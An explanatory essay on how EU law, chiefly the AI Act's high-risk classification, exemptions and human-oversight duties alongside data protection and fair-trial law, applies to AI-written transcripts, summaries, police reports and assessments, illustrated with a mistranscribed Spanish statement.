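# Human oversight and the right to challenge AI-produced records in high-risk uses

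## What AI-produced records are and which rules govern them

An AI-produced record is a transcript, translation, summary, report or assessment about a person that an AI system has wholly or partly written and that an authority or professional keeps on file. Courts, police forces, asylum authorities, clinics and social services use AI to write these records to save their staff hours of typing. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists three tools in the British government's AI Exemplars Programme, which are Justice Transcribe, Minute for local councils, and a tool for discharge summaries in health care. American police forces buy software that turns body-camera audio into draft reports. Officials later read these records when they decide whether to charge a suspect, grant asylum or place a child in care.

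Errors in such records can therefore end up in people's cases, and two safeguards matter most. The first is human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems and which means that competent people can understand, monitor, disregard and stop the system. High-risk systems are those that the Act places under its strictest rules for permitted systems because of their intended purpose. The second safeguard is contestation, which means any procedure by which the person concerned disputes a record, or a decision based on it, and gets an answer. Both safeguards depend heavily on whether someone can still compare the record with what it was based on.

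### From source to decision

Every AI-produced record starts from a recording, an interview or a document. An AI system turns this source into a draft. An official or professional then adopts the draft as the official record, usually by signing it. Someone later makes a decision based on the record, often without ever having heard the recording.

When an officer adopts an AI draft by signing it, any mistake in the software's wording becomes part of the officer's account. People differ over what the signature should involve. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that social workers take full responsibility for AI transcription tools but vary widely in how they understand the "human in the loop". Fradella and White (2026) warn in *AI is writing police reports* that AI drafting can introduce errors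 even when officers check the text.

An invented example shows how the errors arise. A Spanish-speaking woman tells a police officer about her husband, "*No me pegó esa noche*" ("He did not hit me that night"). Her sister sits beside her.

| Error | Text on file | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | "He did not pay me that night." | One vowel separates *pegó* (hit) from *pagó* (paid); a question of violence has become one of money. |
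| Wrong speaker | Sister: "He did not hit me that night." | The sister now appears to be the possible victim. |
| Mistranslation | "She did not hit me that night." | The Spanish sentence has no word for "he" or "she", and the software supplied the wrong one. |
| Invented content | "He did not hit me that night, he was at work." | The husband has an alibi that nobody gave him. |
| Omission | "He did not hit me." | A denial about one night now covers the whole marriage. |
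| Changed wording | "He was not violent that night." | The denial now extends to pushing and threats. |

All six lines are fluent English, and a reader who has only the page has no reason to doubt any of them. The best-known failure of this kind was easier to spot. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up a television playing Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, and the drafting software produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog essay that retells the story, calls this the safest error the technology can make, because nobody would approve the report. The essay presents a hypothetical error as more worrying, in which a suspect reaches "toward" his waistband but the report says he reached "into" it, a small change that can make an ambiguous movement seem like a reason to shoot.

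Software is more likely to mistranscribe some speakers than others. The University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* gives the example of "Boorloo", an Aboriginal name for Perth, which software may not recognise and may replace with something closer to its training data. Omissions can also follow a pattern. Researchers whose work Durham University described in 2026 warn that AI-drafted clinical notes may leave out patients' emotions, social circumstances and own explanations of their illness, because the software favours standardised biomedical content.

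An error in one record can also carry over into records made from it. If a transcript has *pagó* ("paid") where the speaker said *pegó* ("hit"), an accurate translation of the transcript will read "He did not pay me that night." A summary of that translation may mention a dispute about money, and a risk assessment based on the summary may rate the danger of domestic violence as low. The translation, summary and assessment each follow correctly from the text before them, so a checker who compares any of them only with its immediate source will find nothing wrong.

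### Five kinds of record

How far a checker can go back depends on the kind of record.

A transcript has the most direct source, a recording that anyone who has it can play to compare the words, the speakers and the pauses. If the software transcribes live and nobody saves the audio, the transcript can be checked only against the memories of the people who were in the room.

A translation can also be checked against its source, but only by someone who knows both languages. If the original was speech, the checker also needs the recording, because the original-language transcript may be wrong.

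Checking a summary against the recording or transcript requires judgment. A reviewer can see whether the source supports each sentence, but it is harder to decide whether the summary leaves out something important, because two careful people would shorten the same interview differently. The Durham account compares an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, to another clinician in the room rather than to a stenographer. That comparison fits summaries in general, because summarizing involves choosing what to include.

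A drafted report usually has a source for only some of its content. Body-camera audio can confirm what people said, but not that a man's hands shook or that a room smelled of alcohol. Such details come from the officer, or from video if the camera caught them, and the audio will not reveal whether the software invented them. Without video, the officer's memory is the only check, and reading a fluent draft may alter that memory.

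An assessment or score, such as a rating of the risk that someone will reoffend, has no source in the same sense. A checker can verify the date of birth, number of convictions and other data that went into it, but there is no recording to compare with the rating "high risk". An expert can repeat the assessment independently, and researchers can follow many cases to see how often the ratings come true, but neither shows that one person's rating was correct.

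Product names don't reliably show which of these kinds of record a tool produces. Parker lists tools that are sold or described as transcription but also summarise. One product may produce a transcript, a summary and a draft letter from a single meeting, and each output then needs its own check.

### Who holds which role

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its authority, such as a police force or a ministry. Both definitions are in Article 3, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Data protection law has a separate role, the controller, which is the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. The overseer is the person the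 deployer assigns to watch over the system. The affected person is anyone the record describes or whose case it may influence. In the example, that includes the husband, although nobody interviewed him.

One body often holds several roles. A police force that buys a drafting tool is its deployer and normally also the controller of the personal data in the reports. If the force builds the tool itself, it is also the provider, because "putting into service" under the Act includes supply "for own use". The officer who signs the draft may be the only person who looks at the system's output.

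This concentration makes complaining simpler, because the affected person can take every complaint to the same body. It also means that the force that chose the software and adopted the text will judge, at least at first, whether the text is wrong.

### Three bodies of law

The AI Act regulates systems, much as product safety law regulates products. A provider must build and document a high-risk system to a certain standard, and a deployer must use it with certain precautions. These duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer a first interpretation of whether a tool that writes records counts as high-risk. A compliant system can still produce a false sentence about a particular person, and the Act has no procedure for correcting that sentence.

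Data protection law covers information about people, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Personal data must be accurate, and the person concerned can ask to see them and have errors corrected. Most bodies follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680. The Directive applies when a competent authority processes personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. A hospital's note on a patient's injuries therefore falls under the GDPR, while the copy in a detective's case file falls under the Directive. The GDPR also covers a police force's personnel files and the ordinary files of an asylum authority. Because a directive takes effect through national law, a person who disputes a police record relies on the statute that implements it, which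 may limit access and correction to protect an investigation. British law makes the same division, with a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 for law enforcement.

Fair-trial law regulates proceedings, mainly through Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Both protect a party's chance to know and answer the evidence. They also include equality of arms, the principle that neither side may be placed at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. Even an accurate transcript can make proceedings unfair if the prosecution has the recording and the defence does not. The European Court of Human Rights does not apply Article 6 to decisions on the entry, stay or deportation of foreigners, so an asylum applicant in the EU relies on Article 47 instead.

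The misheard verb shows how the three bodies of law differ. Under the AI Act, a supervisory authority could investigate whether the provider had tested the system adequately on Spanish speech, if the system is high-risk. Under data protection law, the woman could demand that the police replace "pay" with "hit". Under fair-trial law, the husband could ask the court for the recording if the state prosecuted him.

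These routes apply in parallel. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive intact, apart from narrow rules on bias detection and on testing. How the duties fit together in practice is still partly unsettled. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in June 2026 that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were still preparing joint guidelines on this.

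### The AI Act's dates after July 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply two years later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them days before that date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

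The legislators gave missing technical standards as a main reason. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline.

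The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III: the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections include the rules on human oversight. Article 86, which grants a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, is in a different chapter and still applies from 2 August 2026. This is awkward because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply for another year.

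Systems already in use follow transitional rules in Article 111.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system of a type first supplied on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Annex III system of a type first supplied earlier, for private bodies, with no significant design change | No date |
| Annex III system of a type first supplied earlier, for public authorities, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |
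| Annex III system of a type first supplied earlier, with a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 | From the change |
| Part of a large EU database such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, supplied before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The grace period depends on when a type and model was first supplied, not when each copy was. Under recital 39, once one unit has been lawfully supplied, later units of the same unchanged design share the grace period. A provider that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore sell the same tool to another police force in 2029. Deployers also benefit, because Article 111 uses the term "operators", which includes them. A force that already uses a drafting tool may have no high-risk duty under the AI Act to assign an overseer until August 2030.

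The 2030 deadline is better read as covering only high-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market. The date appears in a paragraph about existing systems, and Article 113, which sets the ordinary dates, has no exception for public authorities. On this reading, a ministry that acquires a new type of system in 2028 must comply at once. Cooley instead presents 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses similarly broad language.

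Whether a system keeps its grace period will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Orrick writes "substantially modified", and recital 177 of the original Act treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to changes that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. A system from before December 2027 may never have undergone this assessment. Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that may require a new assessment. By that standard, replacing the language model that writes the text would often end the grace period, though the Act does not settle the question.

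## Deciding whether a system that writes records is high-risk

The AI Act treats a tool that writes records in one of three ways. If its purpose is not among the listed high-risk uses, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply. If its purpose is listed but the tool does only minor work, the provider can exempt it but must document and register that decision. Otherwise the tool is high-risk and the full rules apply, including human oversight. The provider decides which case applies before marketing the system, and supervisory authorities can overrule that decision later.

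The most detailed guidance is the draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide on a software vendor's website, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects supervisory authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that departs from them should keep its reasons on file.

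### Intended purpose

Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Two speech-to-text programs that run the same model may therefore belong in different classes if one is sold for board meetings and the other for asylum interviews.

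Many tools that write records can also do other tasks, and their providers may prefer to describe them vaguely. The European Commission tries to prevent this. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service does not exclude it if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. For instance, a vendor could not exclude asylum work in its small print while describing on its website how an immigration office uses the product.

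A vendor might challenge this reading, because the Act separates the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the draft comes close to treating a foreseeable use as an intended one. But without a rule like this, vendors could get lighter treatment by describing their systems more vaguely.

A deployer can also change a tool's class. Under Article 25(1), a body that modifies the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A ministry would do this if it set up an office dictation tool to assess asylum claims. The original provider must normally give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, keeps an exception for a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn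 its system into a high-risk one. The ministry could then have all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

### The listed uses

Annex III is an exhaustive list, which the Commission can change only by a delegated act. Four of its points matter most for records.

| Point | Who uses the system | Listed use |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a) | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Evaluating eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them |
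| 6(c) | Law enforcement authorities, or others on their behalf | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution |
| 7(c) | Asylum and migration authorities, or others on their behalf | Helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints |
| 8(a) | Judicial authorities, or others on their behalf; similar use in alternative dispute resolution | Helping to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts |

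Point 7(c) is much broader than point 6(c). It covers any assistance with examining an application, and the European Commission includes early steps such as analysing what an applicant said in an interview. Point 6(c) covers a single task, and the Commission expressly excludes transcription, translation, searching, structuring information and reconstructing timelines. The same interview software can therefore be on the list when an asylum office uses it but not when the police do.

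Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who uses it. Criminal courts count as both judicial and law enforcement authorities. Prosecutors normally fall under point 6, but may also count as judicial authorities if national law makes them independent enough. A court-appointed expert, such as a psychologist or a social services department, may be acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by one party is not. Software that analyses a family's circumstances for a report could therefore fall under point 8(a) when the court commissions the report but not when a parent's lawyer does.

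Point 5(a) covers access to benefits and services, so it leaves out many records in clinics and social work. A clinical note written to treat a patient is not an evaluation of eligibility, even if the patient later uses it to support a disability claim. The software that writes the note might still be high-risk under the separate route for AI in regulated products, if it is a medical device that requires third-party assessment. A report on whether to take a child into care also fits poorly with point 5(a), because removing a child is not a decision about a benefit.

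Assessments of individual people are more often on the list. The Commission's examples under point 6(a) include software that reads victims' statements and police reports to estimate a person's risk of domestic violence. In the case of the woman whose "*pegó*" ("hit") became "*pagó*" ("paid"), the software that wrongly rated her risk as low would count as high-risk, but the transcription software that caused the mistake might not.

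### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. The reason, given in recital 53, is that such systems do not affect the substance of a decision and so do not materially influence its outcome. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

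- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that turns scanned visa documents into text for indexing qualifies, unless it also labels documents as useful or less useful.
- (b) The system improves the result of a completed human activity. It may correct the grammar of a finished asylum decision, but not add reasons or alter the outcome.
- (c) The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. This rarely applies to writing records.
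- (d) The system performs a preparatory task before an assessment. Recital 53 mentions indexing, searching, processing and linking, and expects the output to have very little potential impact on the assessment that follows.

The order of work matters for condition (b). If a caseworker writes an interview summary and software then tidies the prose, the software is improving a completed human activity. If the software writes the first draft and the caseworker tidies it, there is no completed human activity to improve, and the provider needs to rely on another condition.

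None of the four exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Software that writes records about people always processes personal data automatically, so it is profiling them if it evaluates them. Transcribing the words "I drink every day" does not evaluate the speaker, but a system whose summary rates the speaker as an unreliable witness probably does, and would lose the exemption for that reason alone.

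A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its assessment before marketing the system. According to the Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the list, which condition it meets, and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept both duties in 2026 but reduced the information the provider must enter in the database. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, and they can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

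These duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems. They will help authorities more than affected people, because Article 49(4) puts registrations in law enforcement, migration and asylum in a non-public part of the database. A system not listed in Annex III needs neither a documented assessment nor registration.

### The Commission's examples

The Commission gives examples of hypothetical systems for each listed use. These also appear on the AI Act Service Desk, its online help service. The table shows the examples closest to AI-produced records. It also includes police report drafting, for which the Commission gives no example.

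| System | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text for court hearings | Outside 8(a) | It records words without analysing them |
| Further processing of court transcripts to summarise or select key arguments | Possibly inside 8(a) | It may help the judge interpret the facts |
| Transcription, translation and neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Inside 7(c), but exempt | The task is preparatory; no advice, credibility assessment or legal analysis |
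| Transcription and summary of a benefits interview | Inside 5(a), but exempt | The case handler is present and can check the summary |
| Police interview transcription that flags changes in tone | Outside 6(b), on lie detectors | It draws no conclusion about truthfulness, but may be emotion recognition |
| Analysis of a witness's or asylum applicant's credibility | High-risk under 6(c) or 7(c) | It evaluates evidence |
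| Drafting of police reports from body-camera audio | No example; probably outside point 6 | It evaluates neither evidence nor people, unless it has added functions |

Software may note that a suspect began to speak faster, but if it infers from his voice that he was afraid, it may fall under point 1(c), on emotion recognition. That point covers only inferences from biometric data, which include the voice but, according to the European Commission, not typed text. So a tool that labels a suspect "angry" because of his voice is emotion recognition, but one that does so from the words of the transcript is not. Even a note that his pitch rose, with no emotion inferred, may lead a detective to conclude that he was lying.

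An asylum authority may similarly use an exempt tool to highlight word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements, but the tool loses its exemption if it labels a difference as a credibility concern. Some of the differences it highlights may be transcription errors. If an applicant says "he hit me" in two interviews and one transcript reads "he paid me", the tool will highlight a contradiction that the applicant never made. The official may then doubt the applicant's credibility, even though the tool did not assess it.

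### Transcription in court

The Commission's example of court transcription covers software that separates speakers, adds punctuation and corrects legal terms and names. The transcript may become part of the case file, but the Commission still places the software outside point 8(a) because it gives the judge access to testimony and does not help to research or interpret it. The Commission concedes that "inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights", but maintains that this does not change the system's purpose.

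The objection is that errors in the transcript become errors in the evidence. Suppose a witness says "I can't identify him" and the software writes "I can identify him". A judge who drafts the judgment weeks later, or an appeal court that has only the file, may then interpret a sentence the witness never said. Software that automatically corrects terms adds a further risk, since it could replace a witness's unusual word with a legal term she did not use.

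This objection is strong against one of the Commission's arguments. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that transcription could also count as an ancillary administrative task, which under recital 61 means work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. One of the recital's examples is anonymising judgments. Courts do that after they have decided the case, whereas a transcript that omits a "not" from testimony can change the decision.

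The Commission's main argument is stronger. Point 8(a) lists particular kinds of help, and transcribing speech is not researching, interpreting or applying the law, however serious a mistake may be. The harm transcription errors can do is a better reason to amend Annex III than to stretch its wording. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it.

### Police reports

The examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page include interview transcription and crime-scene reconstruction, but not software that drafts reports. Such software most likely falls outside point 6 because it arranges evidence into a narrative without evaluating the evidence's reliability, and the Commission has excluded transcription, structuring and timeline reconstruction from point 6(c). None of the other uses in point 6 concerns report writing.

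Software that drafts reports can influence decisions, but that alone does not make it high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. The European Commission explains that point 6 mainly addresses systems that are applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. This explains why certain uses are on the list but does not add new ones. It does support an argument for including the software, since a prosecutor may rely on a draft report when deciding whether to bring charges, and the software helps to choose which remarks the prosecutor will see. Drafting reports also has little in common with scheduling patrol shifts, which the Commission gives as an example of administrative work.

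Extra functions can change the tool's classification. If the tool flags conflicts between a witness's account and the video, it evaluates the consistency of evidence and falls under point 6(c). If it also estimates whether the victim will suffer further violence, it falls under point 6(a), and the profiling rule means it cannot be exempted.

A tool that suggests which offence to charge is harder to classify. Applying the law to facts is a listed use for judicial authorities and dispute-resolution bodies, but not for the police. The tool could therefore be on the list when its suggestions go to a prosecutor who counts as a judicial authority, but not when they go to a police officer.

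Oddly, the rules on asylum are stricter. A provider of software that summarises asylum interviews must document and register its exemption, while a provider of software that drafts the report behind a prosecution does not have to file anything. The difference comes from the wording of points 6 and 7 rather than from the severity of the possible harm, since an error in either record could lead to someone losing their liberty.

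### When a summary is neutral

The asylum exemption covers only neutral summaries. According to the European Commission, these cannot advise on next steps, suggest outcomes, assess credibility or link the applicant's statements to the applicable law. In a related example, the Commission describes the permitted summaries as "non-prioritised". Its other examples are even stricter. A tool that extracts location data from a phone must present every item without prioritising any, and a filing tool must not rank or omit documents.

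No summary can literally meet that standard, because a summary must leave things out. Suppose an asylum applicant speaks for three hours and mentions once that the police arrested her cousin over the same political leaflet. If the software's one-page summary omits the arrest, the software has in effect treated it as less important than what it kept.

On a narrow reading, a summary is neutral if it expresses no opinion. This is easy to check, but it would allow a summary to include all the inconsistencies and leave out all the explanations for them.

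A better test is how the software selects what to record. Software could pass by using the same headings for every applicant, following the order of the interview, and giving each topic space in proportion to the time spent on it, rather than picking facts because they help or harm the claim. Software told to "list the facts relevant to persecution" would fail, because it would be using refugee law to decide what to keep. This test also helps explain why the Commission thinks that selecting the "key arguments" from a court transcript may be high-risk, since which arguments are key depends on the decision the judge has to make.

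Software that takes refugee law into account is more likely to keep the cousin's arrest, because the arrest may show that the applicant is in danger. To stay exempt under the test, a provider might stop its software from selecting facts by legal relevance, but the resulting "neutral" summaries could leave out more of what matters. The provider could reduce this problem by testing the software on interviews in which the decisive fact comes up only once, and by including the results in its documented assessment.

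### When the software invents something

The asylum exemption does not cover a system that goes beyond transcribing, translating or neutrally summarising, "for example by introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". The Commission does not explain whether this limit applies only to what the provider designed the system to do or also to its mistakes. This matters because language models sometimes add things that nobody said.

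There are good reasons to count mistakes. The Commission's sentence does not mention intention, and the exemptions are supposed to be narrow. Recital 53 also expects a preparatory task to have very little potential impact on the later assessment, but an invented admission in a summary could defeat an asylum claim.

The rest of the test, however, depends on the intended purpose, which the provider must assess before the system reaches the market, and no provider intends its software to invent statements. If every mistake counted, almost any tool built on a language model could lose an exemption that the Commission has expressly offered to such tools, and nobody would know whether a system was high-risk until someone found an error.

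The Commission exempts translation, so it cannot mean to deny the exemption to every system that adds a word. For example, any translator, human or machine, must add "he" or "she" to put "*No me pegó esa noche*" into English.

The exclusion therefore makes most sense as a rule about design, but a provider's good intentions alone should not determine what counts as the design. If the provider's own tests show that the tool regularly fills gaps in people's accounts to make them read smoothly, and the provider sells it anyway, then filling gaps is part of the design. An authority reviewing the classification under Article 80 would have good grounds to reject the exemption. If the tool made up details only rarely and unpredictably, its classification would not change.

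The Commission could settle the matter in the final guidelines by writing "intended to introduce", or by explaining how frequent errors affect the exemption. If the exemption depends only on what a tool is designed to do, the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to an exempt tool that occasionally adds a made-up sentence. The person described in that sentence would have to rely on data protection and fair-trial law, which apply however the system is classified.

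### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

According to the European Commission, having an official read every draft does not affect whether a system is on the high-risk list, because it does not change the software's purpose. Human oversight is also one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. If a provider could avoid that status by promising oversight, it would no longer have a legal duty to keep the promise.

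The official's role can still help show that the software's task is minor, and it matters considerably in the benefits examples. The Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It exempts software that transcribes and summarises a benefits interview to the extent that the handler is present and "able to check the summary". By contrast, it treats a chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about an individual claim as high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision.

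These exemptions are optimistic about how well people will check the system's output. A handler who can check a summary may not, especially after a long day of interviews. The Commission recognises this problem elsewhere in the draft. It classifies lie detectors at borders as high-risk even when a human makes the final decision, partly because of overreliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A summary is less suggestive than a lie detector's verdict, but a handler can also rely on it too much.

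The provider also cannot control how a benefits office uses the summaries. It can write in its instructions that the interviewer must check each summary, but if the office later sends them to staff who were not at the interview, the condition that justified the exemption no longer holds. The office might become responsible as a provider under Article 25 if the change amounts to a new intended purpose, but the draft does not address this case.

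### Why linked modules count as one system

A provider could try to split a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. To prevent this, the European Commission assesses several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A module that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption.

In one of the Commission's examples, software for judges who handle many similar cases extracts the facts from a claim, finds similar past decisions, and suggests text for the judgment. Extracting and grouping the facts would be a preparatory task if the software did nothing else, but the complete system falls under point 8(a). Likewise, if an asylum assistant transcribes an interview, summarises it and flags doubtful statements, the flagging makes the whole assistant high-risk, including the transcription.

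Separate products are harder to classify. A police force may buy transcription software from one company and a domestic-violence risk tool from another, and an officer may copy the text from one to the other. The Commission allows a preparatory function to remain exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The transcription software is separable, but its transcript feeds the risk assessment. Applied strictly, the second condition would also rule out the exemption for asylum transcription, because officials use those transcripts to decide claims.

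A more workable test would be whether somebody has configured the products to operate together. Under that test, a police force that connects the transcription software directly to the risk tool creates a combined high-risk system and may have to meet the provider's duties for it. If an officer only pastes the text across, the risk tool remains high-risk and the transcription software keeps its own class, although the same misheard verb can reach the assessment either way.

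## What deployers must do to oversee a high-risk system

When a tool that writes records is high-risk, the provider and the deployer share responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do this and give them what they need. A police force that buys such a tool therefore has to arrange the oversight itself, because the provider can't guarantee that anyone will carry it out.

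### How the provider's choices shape the deployer's duty

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a warning that appears when the audio is too noisy, or instruct the deployer to replay the recording before signing. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but within that limit a provider may be able to add an instruction to the manual instead of building an expensive feature.

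*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act places only minimal obligations on deployers to implement these measures. Article 26(3) partly supports this view because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. But Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions. If the instructions require caseworkers to replay every passage that the software marks as uncertain, an office that skips this step breaches the Act, but if they only recommend "appropriate human review", an office can comply while doing very little. A buyer should therefore read the oversight section of the instructions before signing the contract.

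### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It covers every kind of high-risk system, so applying it to records takes some interpretation.

Under point (a), overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor its operation. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. An average accuracy figure is little use to someone who handles interviews in Tigrinya if the provider tested mainly on Spanish. Monitoring also requires reviewing many files. A caseworker who restores one missing date will probably treat it as a slip, while a colleague who sees forty files may notice that the software regularly drops dates in one language.

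Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency known as automation bias. For example, an official who knows that a fluent draft makes her less watchful might listen to the key passages before reading the text.

Point (c) requires the ability to interpret the output correctly. Quotation marks in a summary may enclose an applicant's exact words or the software's paraphrase, and the reader needs to know which. "The applicant reported no violence" could mean that she denied it or that nobody asked. A link from each sentence to the matching moment in the recording would help with both problems.

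Point (d) covers the power not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An official disregards a draft by setting it aside and writing from the recording, and overrides it by changing the wording. Reversing it could mean withdrawing an adopted record and telling everyone who has used it. This is much harder, because the text may have reached a translator, a lawyer and the person deciding the claim. The Act does not specify whether the power to reverse continues after adoption, but if it ended there, it would add little to the power to override.

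Under point (e), overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state. For live transcription, this should mean that the audio recording continues when the transcription software stops. Otherwise the interviewer loses the source recording as well as the draft transcript.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of oversight and penalties, argues that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. An official who sits through a whole interview may still fail this test if the software files the summary before she can change it.

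### Article 26, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26, but the current text reproduced by Osborne Clarke shows no change to their wording.

Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. In practice, someone must turn those instructions into office rules and revise the rules when the provider updates the software.

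Paragraph 2 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A person overseeing a transcript of an interview in Dari needs to know Dari or have an interpreter's help. Training should cover the mistakes the particular system makes. Authority includes the power to reject a draft without a manager's approval, and support includes access to the recording and enough time to use it. The Act sets no minimum hours, maximum caseload or required qualification. It also doesn't prevent the person who signs a record from being its only overseer.

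Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's other legal duties and its freedom to organise its own resources. An office can therefore choose how to arrange oversight, but it can't leave an overseer without time or authority, because paragraph 2 still applies.

Paragraph 4 requires the deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. "Representative" suits a large dataset better than a single interview. For a record, the closest equivalent is a recording that captures every speaker clearly. If an office gives the interpreter a microphone but not the applicant, the applicant's own words may be inaudible on the recording, and nobody can later check the interpretation against them.

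Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. "Risk" here is a term from product safety law. It means a possible harm, including to fundamental rights, that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One misheard word would seldom meet that test, but an error rate well above the figure in the provider's instructions might. The deployer therefore needs to count errors to know when it must act.

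Deployers must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. These incidents include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If an asylum office refuses a claim because an AI-produced record includes an admission the applicant never made, the office may have to report a serious incident. Police forces must still report, but they can leave out sensitive operational data, meaning information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

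The remaining paragraphs cover matters such as logs, cooperation with authorities, and information for workers and affected people. Under paragraph 8, a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database.

### Impact assessments, AI literacy and fines

Article 27 generally requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they risk. It must also describe how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints. This makes the assessment a good place to plan how people can dispute a record.

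The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need approval. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, though an assessment of Spanish interviews may be a poor guide to interviews in Tigrinya. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer can also refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment it has already written. Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they form part of a regulated product. A hospital whose note-writing software is high-risk as a medical device must still arrange oversight, but Article 27 does not require it to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

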